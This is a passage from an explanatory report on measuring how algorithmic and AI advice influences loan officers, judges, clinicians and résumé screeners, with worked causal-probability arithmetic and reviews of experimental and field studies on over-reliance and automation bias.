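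Guo and colleagues criticise the common practice of calling every acceptance of wrong advice "over-reliance". The first officer gets 55 files right and would get 60 right by always following the system, which suggests that she relies on it too little. Yet 30 of her 45 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, so the common definition would make over-reliance her main fault. Guo and colleagues instead distinguish between the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Most of her loss is of the second kind, since her colleague follows the system exactly as often and does far better.

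The two ratios can also show differences that are lost in a single overall figure. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

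An older but still common way of counting over-reliance looks only at the advice and the final decision. A person who was wrong from the start, received equally wrong advice and stayed wrong therefore counts as over-reliant, even though the advice changed nothing. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies count this way. A regulator who read a high over-reliance figure as a measure of influence could be badly misled.

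All of these measures of appropriate reliance require someone to know the right answer. A lender can learn that a borrower defaulted, but not whether the carpenter it turned down would have repaid. The measures also assess whether the influence was good, not whether there was any. Officers who follow a system only when it is right will have excellent ratios, but the system may still be changing a fifth of their decisions.

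### Three hundred recommendations to deny

Most lenders don't record an officer's view before the officer sees the recommendation. They have only the recommendation and the final decision, from which they can calculate an agreement rate and an override rate. To learn more, a lender can hide the advice in randomly chosen cases.

Suppose a system recommends denial for 600 applicants. The lender randomly divides the applicants into two groups of 300 and shows the recommendation only to the officers handling one group. Those officers deny 270 applicants, while the officers who don't see the recommendation deny 240.

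The agreement rate is 270 ÷ 300 = 90%, and the override rate is 10%. Officers who had never seen the recommendation made the same decision 80% of the time, so the advice added about 30 denials. Without that comparison, the agreement and override rates can't show whether officers rubber-stamp the system's recommendations or think for themselves. An event study in a securities case estimates a share's normal movement from its past, but here the hidden files give the normal rate of denial directly.

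The figure of 30 extra denials is an estimate, because chance affects which applicants land in which set. With sets of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to about 47.

If the advice never turned a denial into an approval, 30 of the 270 denials (11%) depended on it. Those 30 people are half of the 60 whom officers would have approved without the advice. The same trial therefore yields accurate figures of 90%, 50% and 11%. A law that applied when advice "determined most outcomes" would have to specify which outcomes to count.

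### Why none of the 270 can prove it

Suppose the carpenter is one of the 270 people whom an officer turned down after seeing the recommendation. He wants to show that he would have got the loan without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity for such questions. Here it is the probability that the officer would have approved him without the advice, given that she saw the advice and denied him:

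probability of necessity = P(approval if hidden | advice shown and application denied)

The trial can't give this probability exactly, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same applicant both ways. But it does set limits. With random assignment, and writing "shown" and "hidden" for the two sets, they are:

lower limit = [P(deny | shown) − P(deny | hidden)] ÷ P(deny | shown), or zero if that is negative

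upper limit = the smaller of P(deny | shown) and P(approve | hidden), ÷ P(deny | shown)

For the carpenter, the lower limit is (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.90 = 11%, and the upper limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 22%. Between 30 and 60 of the 270 denials therefore depended on the advice. The table shows the two extremes. Either would produce exactly the results the lender saw.

| Outcome for the 300 applicants whose officers saw the advice | If the advice never turned a denial into an approval | If it did so as often as the figures allow |
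|---|---|---|
| Denial with or without the advice | 240 | 210 |
| Denial only with the advice | 30 | 60 |
| Approval only with the advice | 0 | 30 |
| Approval with or without the advice | 30 | 0 |

A recommendation to deny could lead to an approval. An officer who distrusts the software might see "deny", go back to the file to check, and find the contract she had missed. If this never happens, the lower limit is the exact answer. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain that data can sometimes contradict an assumption of this kind but can't confirm it, because it concerns two outcomes for one person and only one of them occurs.

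A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures, the chance that the advice changed the carpenter's result is at most 22%, so he loses, as does each of the other 269. The lender could win every case even though about 30 of these people, and perhaps as many as 60, would have got loans without its advice.

Courts have often looked for a relative risk above 2, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as common with the suspected cause as without it. If nothing else distorts the comparison, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half. The relative risk here is 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125. It could never reach 2, because officers already deny 80% of these applicants without advice. The more often a system recommends what officers would have done anyway, the harder it is for any one applicant to win with such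 statistics. Dawid and colleagues add that a relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that the probability is one half or less, because its upper limit may still be above one half.

A bigger trial wouldn't narrow the limits for the carpenter. With 300,000 files in each set and the same rates, they would still be 11% and 22%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) calls this uncertainty irreducible, and it remains even with the best possible data on groups. In a smaller trial the limits are also uncertain, and *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) develops confidence intervals for them.

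### Facts that narrow the range

Knowing more about the applicant can narrow the limits, even though studying more applicants can't. Suppose that 60 people in each set of 300 have irregular incomes, as the carpenter does. Officers deny 50 of these 60 when they see the recommendation and 20 when they don't. They deny 220 of the remaining 240 either way, so the totals are still 270 and 240. For an applicant with an irregular income, the lower limit is now (50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60% and the upper limit is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. The carpenter can now say that the advice probably changed the decision.

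Sixty files is a small number, and an analyst who tries enough groupings will find one with a large effect by chance. The lender and the carpenter would each have a preferred way to divide the files, so someone should fix the groups before seeing the results. The range will often include one half, and then the statistics don't settle the matter. Dawid and colleagues end by sympathising with a judge who has to decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the figure between 0.4 and 0.8.

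Tian and Pearl show that ordinary records can also help when combined with a trial. In their invented lawsuit, a man died after choosing to take a drug. A trial found 16 deaths per 1,000 people with the drug and 14 without it, which by itself puts the lower limit on the probability of necessity at 12.5%. In ordinary life, 2 of every 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it. In a group with 1,000 of each, the trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 deaths among people who avoided it account for all of those. The two users who died must therefore have died because of the drug, so the probability of necessity is 100%.

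The numbers are admittedly contrived, but the method would suit a lender whose officers choose when to open the score. If officers open it mainly when they are unsure, a trial across all files will understate how often the score changes the decision on the files where they opened it. The lender could correct for this only if it had logged when officers opened the score.

### Evidence about one decision

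The most useful record is the loan officer's own judgement, entered before the system displays its advice. If she typed "deny" and later denied the loan, the advice didn't reverse her decision. If she typed "approve" but denied the loan after seeing the advice, the advice is the most likely reason, although she may have changed her mind because she looked at the file a second time.

A lender can check for this by sometimes asking officers to reconsider without showing them anything new. Suppose they reverse 3% of their provisional approvals after a plain second look, and 15% after seeing a "deny" recommendation. If the lender assigned the files at random, the lower limit on the probability of necessity for a reversed approval is (15 − 3) ÷ 15 = 80%. From the 300-file figures alone, the carpenter could establish a lower limit of no more than 22%. One line that the officer typed before she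 saw the score would help him more than any number of extra files.

But asking for a first judgement changes how people use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of dogs along with an AI tool's findings. Some saw the findings at once, and others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. So if a lender starts recording first judgements in January, its records may understate how much the scores influenced its loan officers before then. Asking for a first judgement may also make decisions worse where the advice is good.

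A first judgement isn't always independent of the system either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from two systems, one of which was trained on far too many dengue cases. As people worked with that system, they chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice on a case. Software that selects which facts people see can have a similar effect. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who sees only the test results that an algorithm picks and learns to interpret only those tests, so her later unaided opinions depend partly on the algorithm's earlier choices.

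Viewing logs are easier to collect and require no extra work from the officer. If a log shows that she never opened the score, it didn't influence that decision, unless a colleague told her about it or the software had already sorted her files by it. A log showing that she opened it only after entering a final denial is nearly as good evidence that it didn't influence her. If she opened the score before deciding, the log proves only that she could have used it.

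Officers' logs won't cover applications that the system removed before anyone saw them. To check these, the lender needs a list of the removed applications and the rule that removed each one. It could then have officers review a random sample without seeing the scores. If they approve 25 out of 100, about a quarter of the applicants the system removed would probably have received a loan without the filter.

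Time spent is weaker evidence. An officer who spent a few seconds on the bank statements can't have read them properly, but one who had them open for ten minutes may have been on the phone. In the radiology study, one group agreed with the tool more than the other, but both took about the same time, so the timings alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Tests of a whole system

Randomly withholding the advice, as in the 300-file trial, is the most direct way to measure a system's effect on a group of decisions. But people may respond to advice differently when they see it only some of the time.

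*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge deciding on pre-trial release saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might largely ignore a score that is missing half the time, but come to depend on one that is always available. The trial would then underestimate the effect of providing the score in every case.

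A simple version of their model shows how large the error could be. Suppose that, without advice, officers would approve 60 of 300 applicants for whom the system recommends denial. When they see advice they disagree with, their chance of following it is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of files on which they see advice. If they see it on half their files, the chance is 0.4, and the advice changes 24 decisions in 300. If they see it on every file, the chance is 0.6, and the advice changes 36. A trial that hid the advice half the time would therefore miss a third of the effect of showing it on every file.

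A trial that hides half of the warnings can also exaggerate the effect of the advice, because officers may be able to act on only so many warnings and so respond less as warnings become more frequent. Raji and Liu propose randomising by person, so that some officers always see the advice and others never do. That requires a good number of officers, because with only two, a difference between them may only reflect that one is stricter.

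Raji and Liu haven't observed this effect in real judges. Their evidence is a mathematical model and simulations that used data from the Wisconsin trial. The researchers who ran the trial found no significant evidence that showing the score in one case affected the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu reply that the test changed the order of the cases but not the share that had a score, so it couldn't have detected a response to that share. A lender could test for the effect by showing the advice on 25% of files in some offices, 50% in others and 100% in the rest.

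Another option is to plant wrong advice. The lender could take 40 applications that plainly deserve approval, attach a recommendation to deny each one, and mix them in with the real files. These applications should be made up, so that no real person is denied a loan because of the test. The lender would also give the same 40 without a recommendation to comparable officers, because some officers would deny a few of them anyway. If officers deny 14 with the wrong advice and 2 without it, the advice caused about 12 bad decisions in 40.

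Planted errors work best if they resemble real ones. Officers can easily catch a recommendation that plainly contradicts the file, but a real error might be a score that is ten points too low. If tests are frequent, an officer who keeps finding planted errors may also start to reject sound advice. Raji and Liu model people who follow a system less as they see it make more mistakes.

### Records written for an auditor

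Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure for accountants who use language models. The accountant records her own estimate, sees the model's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then writes down her conclusion and which advice she accepted or rejected. They have tested parts of the record-keeping but not whether accountants reach better judgements with it. They warn that compulsory checks can become a formality, and that an accountant may be reluctant to revise a mistaken first estimate.

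Recording a judgement before seeing the output is at greater risk of becoming a formality when the records have legal value. Under one of Colorado's proposed standards, such a record helps an employer show that the output didn't materially influence the decision. A lender in a similar position could tell its officers to enter "deny" on every doubtful file, look at the score, and change the entry to "approve" where the system recommends it. Every rejected applicant's file would then show that the officer chose to deny before seeing the score. The records would be genuine, even though the system had decided which of the doubtful applicants to approve.

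An auditor who looked only at the denials would not notice that officers were entering provisional denials they didn't mean. She would have to count the changes in both directions, which would show that officers had reversed many provisional denials and almost no provisional approvals. She could also check whether officers wrote the same reason on file after file, or entered a judgement before they could have opened the bank statements. The best check would be to compare the provisional entries with officers' final decisions on files where the lender had withheld the score at random. If officers provisionally deny 70% of applicants but deny only 40% when they have to decide without a score, the provisional entries aren't their real judgements.

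## How far do people follow algorithmic advice in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can give bad advice on purpose to see who follows it, which a lender can't easily do with real applicants. People's responses to algorithmic advice in experiments range from near-total deference to near-indifference, depending a good deal on the task and on who is doing it.

### Aversion and appreciation

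Two well-known papers seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, such as forecasts of how well MBA students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for a numerical estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. People moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

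The two findings are compatible because the set-ups differ. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they could accept part of its advice. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also gave it less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. A new scoring system might therefore have a lot of influence on a trainee, but much less on a loan officer who remembers two borrowers it got badly wrong.

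### Predicting who will reoffend

Early experiments found modest effects in tasks that resemble a court's work. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them an algorithm's prediction and let them reconsider. The advice changed their predictions in 7% of all cases, including those where they already agreed with the algorithm. If they had disagreed with it in a third of cases, for instance, they would have switched in about a fifth of those.

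In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that participants predicted defendants' risk less accurately than an algorithm did, even when they could see its score, and couldn't judge well how accurate the algorithm was. The scores also tended to raise participants' risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss the part of this racial disparity that comes from how people respond to the score.

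### Choosing between equally good candidates

Newer work on hiring has found a much stronger influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White men and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which someone chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often White candidates were in the majority.

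The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate bias on tests of real language models and added an extreme version in which the system recommended candidates from only one group.

| What the system recommended | White majority, high-paid jobs | White majority, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| no recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| one candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
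| mostly the other group | 25% | 23% |
| only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the system was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as it did. They fell measurably short of matching the system only when its recommendations were extreme.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, because the researchers had picked work histories that an earlier group of people rated alike. Participants could follow the system without choosing a worse candidate, and may have used it to break a tie. So we can't infer from the 90% what they would do if one candidate were clearly better. But real employers also face near-ties, and a bias is hard to notice when every choice it leads to can be justified.

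Even an effect this large wouldn't settle an individual candidate's claim. For the high-paid jobs, we can compare recommendations of only White candidates with balanced ones, using the same arithmetic as for the 300 loan applicants. Between 46% and 57% of the choices that favoured White candidates depended on the biased advice. That range includes one half, so a court would need to know more about the particular decision.

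Participants' opinions of the advice were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for a high-paid job when the system recommended only the other group than when it recommended nobody. Those who said the recommendations weren't important shifted by 49 points on average when the extreme advice ran against racial stereotypes, but by only 4 when it matched them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason for caution when a manager sincerely says that a score was "just one input".

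### Professionals who mostly ignored the system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a very different result among people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

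Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, and others had help from one of two systems. The "fair" system did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" one used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned people who got the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system than they did by relying on their own judgment.

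The advice mattered more than these figures suggest. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. Weak advice that pushes in the same direction on every file can change who gets jobs and loans overall, even when the agreement rate suggests that people are deciding for themselves.

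The paper describes its result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the money the professionals gave up by relying on the systems too little to benefit from their accuracy. It fits the shift against women less well, because the professionals still picked up some of the generic system's bias.

The two hiring experiments differ in too many ways for us to say exactly why one found so much more deference. The professionals had a financial incentive to choose well, and they wrote down which kinds of applicant they preferred before seeing which kinds the system favored. Their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. The résumé screeners had no such incentive, did not write down their preferences first, and had to choose between candidates whom the researchers had made as alike as possible.

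### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure the harm from wrong advice more directly, because researchers usually know the correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

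Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

A chatbot can mislead doctors too, even when they have been trained to question its output and don't have to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unmodified recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

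Physicians offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The average also includes physicians who did not consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

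But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from right advice helping one group, rather than from wrong advice harming the other. This is the right comparison for a patient who complains that the advice was faulty, but it doesn't show whether the patient would have been better off if the doctor had never used ChatGPT.

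In an earlier trial in the United States, doctors made little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access would probably have done much better if they had adopted all its answers, though the researchers may also have been better than the physicians at prompting it.

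*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. In an experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions didn't improve performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, when the two partly overlapped.

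A loan officer could make the same mistake by treating the system's score as a second opinion when it reflects the same four bad months she saw in the bank statements. Suppose she thinks at first that default is as likely as not, and that either the statements or the score alone would move her to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the two were independent evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the score came entirely from the same statements, it would add nothing, and she should stay at 75%.

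### Forty clinicians and two hundred knees

A study in China shows that AI advice can have both good and bad influence. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomised which came first and left two weeks between the rounds.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the AI, which was also better than the system's own accuracy of about 91%. They knew enough to reject some of the system's mistakes, and they used its advice to correct many of their own.

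The detailed results give rough estimates of the two reliance ratios. In 10.7% of the 8,000 readings, the clinician was wrong without the AI and the AI was right. With the AI's help, the clinician got 97% of these right. In another 7%, the clinician was right without the AI and the AI was wrong. The clinician kept the right answer in 76% of these. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, since people don't always read the same scan the same way twice. On the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from about 77% without its help to 67% with it.

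Clinicians made 290 mistakes with the AI, of which 132 (45.5%) came from automation bias, meaning that the clinician followed the AI's bad advice. The researchers emphasised this percentage, but it makes the problem sound bigger than it was. The same clinicians made roughly 1,020 mistakes without the AI, so a patient would be much safer with clinicians who had its help.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Like the résumé screeners who dismissed the recommendations, they gave unreliable accounts of its influence.

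The researchers also estimated that withholding the software's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead would reduce the number of misled readings by 42% and the number of corrected ones by only 3%. They used the same readings to choose the scans and to estimate the effect, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. In a separate simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the system, but showing all of them was better when the system was more accurate.

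### What makes people rely on advice

A good early record probably increases trust, which is why the mammography study began with ten correct suggestions. No comparison group saw an early mistake, so the study couldn't measure how much those ten mattered. The evidence on stated accuracy is also limited. The knee clinicians saw a confidence level beside each diagnosis and a warning that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. The AI still misled them most often in the low-confidence range, but it also made the most mistakes there. Without a group that saw no confidence levels, we can't tell whether the labels had no effect or kept clinicians from being misled even more often.

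Reliance also depends on how hard the task is. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when the task was easy. People also seem to defer more when the output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. For example, a loan officer can check an applicant's income against his bank statements, but she has no way to check a prediction that he'll default next spring.

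Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but experts also gain less from correct advice. In the knee study, the AI misled each specialist on 1.6 scans on average and each non-specialist on 4.5. It corrected each specialist on only 4.4 scans and each non-specialist on about 36. The non-specialists were right to rely on it more, because they had more to gain. A law that treats heavy reliance as a sign of poor review would count against the people the advice helps most.

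Explanations are a common remedy in both law and software design, but their record is mixed. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that biased diagnostic AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by just over 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw explanations, the loss was only slightly smaller, at about nine points, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

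The type of explanation matters too. A local explanation concerns the case at hand, for example by marking the suspicious part of a scan, while a global one concerns how the system reaches its conclusions more generally. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports an experiment comparing the two:

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
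| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations made physicians quicker to trust the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians' accuracy rose 7.5 points when the AI was right and fell 2.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, a hospital should prefer local explanations unless its AI is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. But neither kind of explanation helped much when the AI misread a scan, since physicians got only about a quarter of those scans right. A law that requires explanations so that people can catch errors may therefore improve decisions on average without helping people catch many more errors.

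These studies offer little direct evidence on whether time pressure makes people follow AI advice more, though it plausibly could. The résumé screeners all had four minutes per round, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have changed their decisions. In the knee study, the AI cut the non-specialists' average reading time from 16 seconds to 9, while the specialists' time hardly changed. The non-specialists may have checked less, or they may have found the cases easier. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output.

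Having people judge first seems more promising, since it made the veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with their AI tool. It may also help explain the gap between the 7% of changed predictions about defendants and the 90% in résumé screening, because only the first group committed to an answer before seeing the advice. But those two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

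Studies in which everyone answers before seeing the advice can't show what effect answering first has. For example, in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had all 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain before they saw GPT-4's advice, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice straight away.

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of existing reviews, found that the reviews generally present remedies for automation bias, such as training, explanations and human oversight, as advice or design principles, without pooling evidence on whether these remedies work. It does mention an experiment on cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make a person stop and think before accepting an answer.

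### What a laboratory task leaves out

Researchers who plant errors need enough of them to measure their effect, so their systems are often wrong far more often than a usable product would be. The mammography system was wrong on 12 of the 40 cases after its perfect start, and ChatGPT's altered recommendations were wrong on three of six cases. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points, a system that is wrong 30% of the time causes 18 extra mistakes per 100 cases, while one that is wrong 3% of the time causes about two. The estimate of two may be too low, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

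Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, also point out that experiments make human and machine predictions comparable by simplifying the information that real judges face. A judge in a courtroom may notice remorse, or a gang tattoo, that no algorithm has recorded, and this might make her right to depart from the advice. She may also depart from it wrongly because she is tired or swayed by a defendant's demeanour. A short written description removes most of both kinds of influence.

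In medicine, too, most randomised studies of language models have used static written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A written case gives a doctor the same facts whatever she thinks of the advice, but when she talks to a patient she decides what to ask next, so a suggestion during the conversation can change which facts she learns.

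Most experiments are also short. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices and never learned during the task whether they had chosen well. In later interviews, some complained about the lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A loan officer in her fifth year with a scoring system, by contrast, has seen some of the borrowers it approved default and has had time to form habits.

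Finally, participants in experiments don't usually answer to an employer for their decisions. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. In the experiment, they could ignore the system without explaining why. The same people might follow a score on nearly every file at a bank that required a written reason for each departure from it.

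## How far do officials and professionals follow algorithms at work?

Bail judges in one large American city override more than half of the recommendations to detain someone, while clerks in Polish job centres used to override fewer than one in a hundred outputs. These officials make real decisions, and they may know things about a case that the software doesn't. But as with the loan officer, an override rate doesn't measure influence. The most useful studies also estimate what officials would have done without the output.

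### Bail in Dane County

The best evidence comes from criminal courts. Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant or what sentence to impose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these scores have had at most modest effects on such decisions.

Their review includes a meta-analysis by Viljoen and co-authors (2019), who pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% (an odds ratio of 0.63). If a court had been locking up 40 of every 100 people, that would lower the number to about 30. The odds of reoffending also fell, by 15%. These would be substantial effects, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Risk tools are also a popular part of wider reforms to reduce incarceration (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018), so it's hard to tell what the tools themselves contributed.

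The Dane County trial, in which one judge saw a risk score in only half of the cases, avoids this problem. The judge had to decide soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), draws on people's age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation for one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Their counts give the following rates:

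| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond, where the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement isn't evidence of influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate for cases where the judge saw the recommendation.

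The PSA hardly changed how many people had to post bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But the table suggests that two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. With the PSA, the judge set bail more often when it recommended bail and less often when it didn't. The trial is too small to measure either change precisely, but the overall rise of 5.6 points in agreement with its recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance. Some people in Dane County probably had to post bail because of the PSA, while others avoided it.

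A defendant couldn't prove much with these figures. If the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail and set it, the probability that the recommendation changed the decision is between 16% and 100%, calculated as for the 300 loan applicants.

The PSA didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and following it alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. The earlier analysis found some signs that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky. Only one judge took part, so the trial can't show how other judges would respond.

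### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges rejected a much larger share of recommendations, but the recommendations still influenced them. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. If the guidelines called for jail or prison but the offender's score was low enough, the judge received a recommendation to impose a different punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges followed these recommendations only 44% of the time.

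To measure the recommendation's influence, they compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that only those below the cutoff were recommended for diversion. Those offenders were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected who went to prison and for how long, even with an override rate of 56%.

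The state wanted to send fewer people to prison, but the risk score didn't reduce the number of nonviolent offenders locked up. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a reason to be stricter. An offender who scored slightly too high for diversion might have gone to prison because of the score, even though nobody had recommended a harsher sentence for him. His case wouldn't appear in a count of the recommendations that judges followed.

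Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended sentence range. Offenders just above its first cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. Yet after Virginia adopted the score, sentences for rape fell by about 24% relative to sentences for other crimes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover for shorter sentences. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

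Judges had other reasons to depart from the score for nonviolent offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous adult incarcerations. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they diverted offenders under 23 more often than older people with the same score and recommended sentence, by 6 or 7 percentage points. A judge may trust the prediction that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still depart from the score because prison seems wrong for someone so young. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration from the use of the score.

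In Pennsylvania, a similar sentencing tool seems to have had even less effect. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, judges routinely ignored the tool's recommendations and called them "useless" and "a waste of time". Some officials didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it.

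### Who is right when a judge disagrees?

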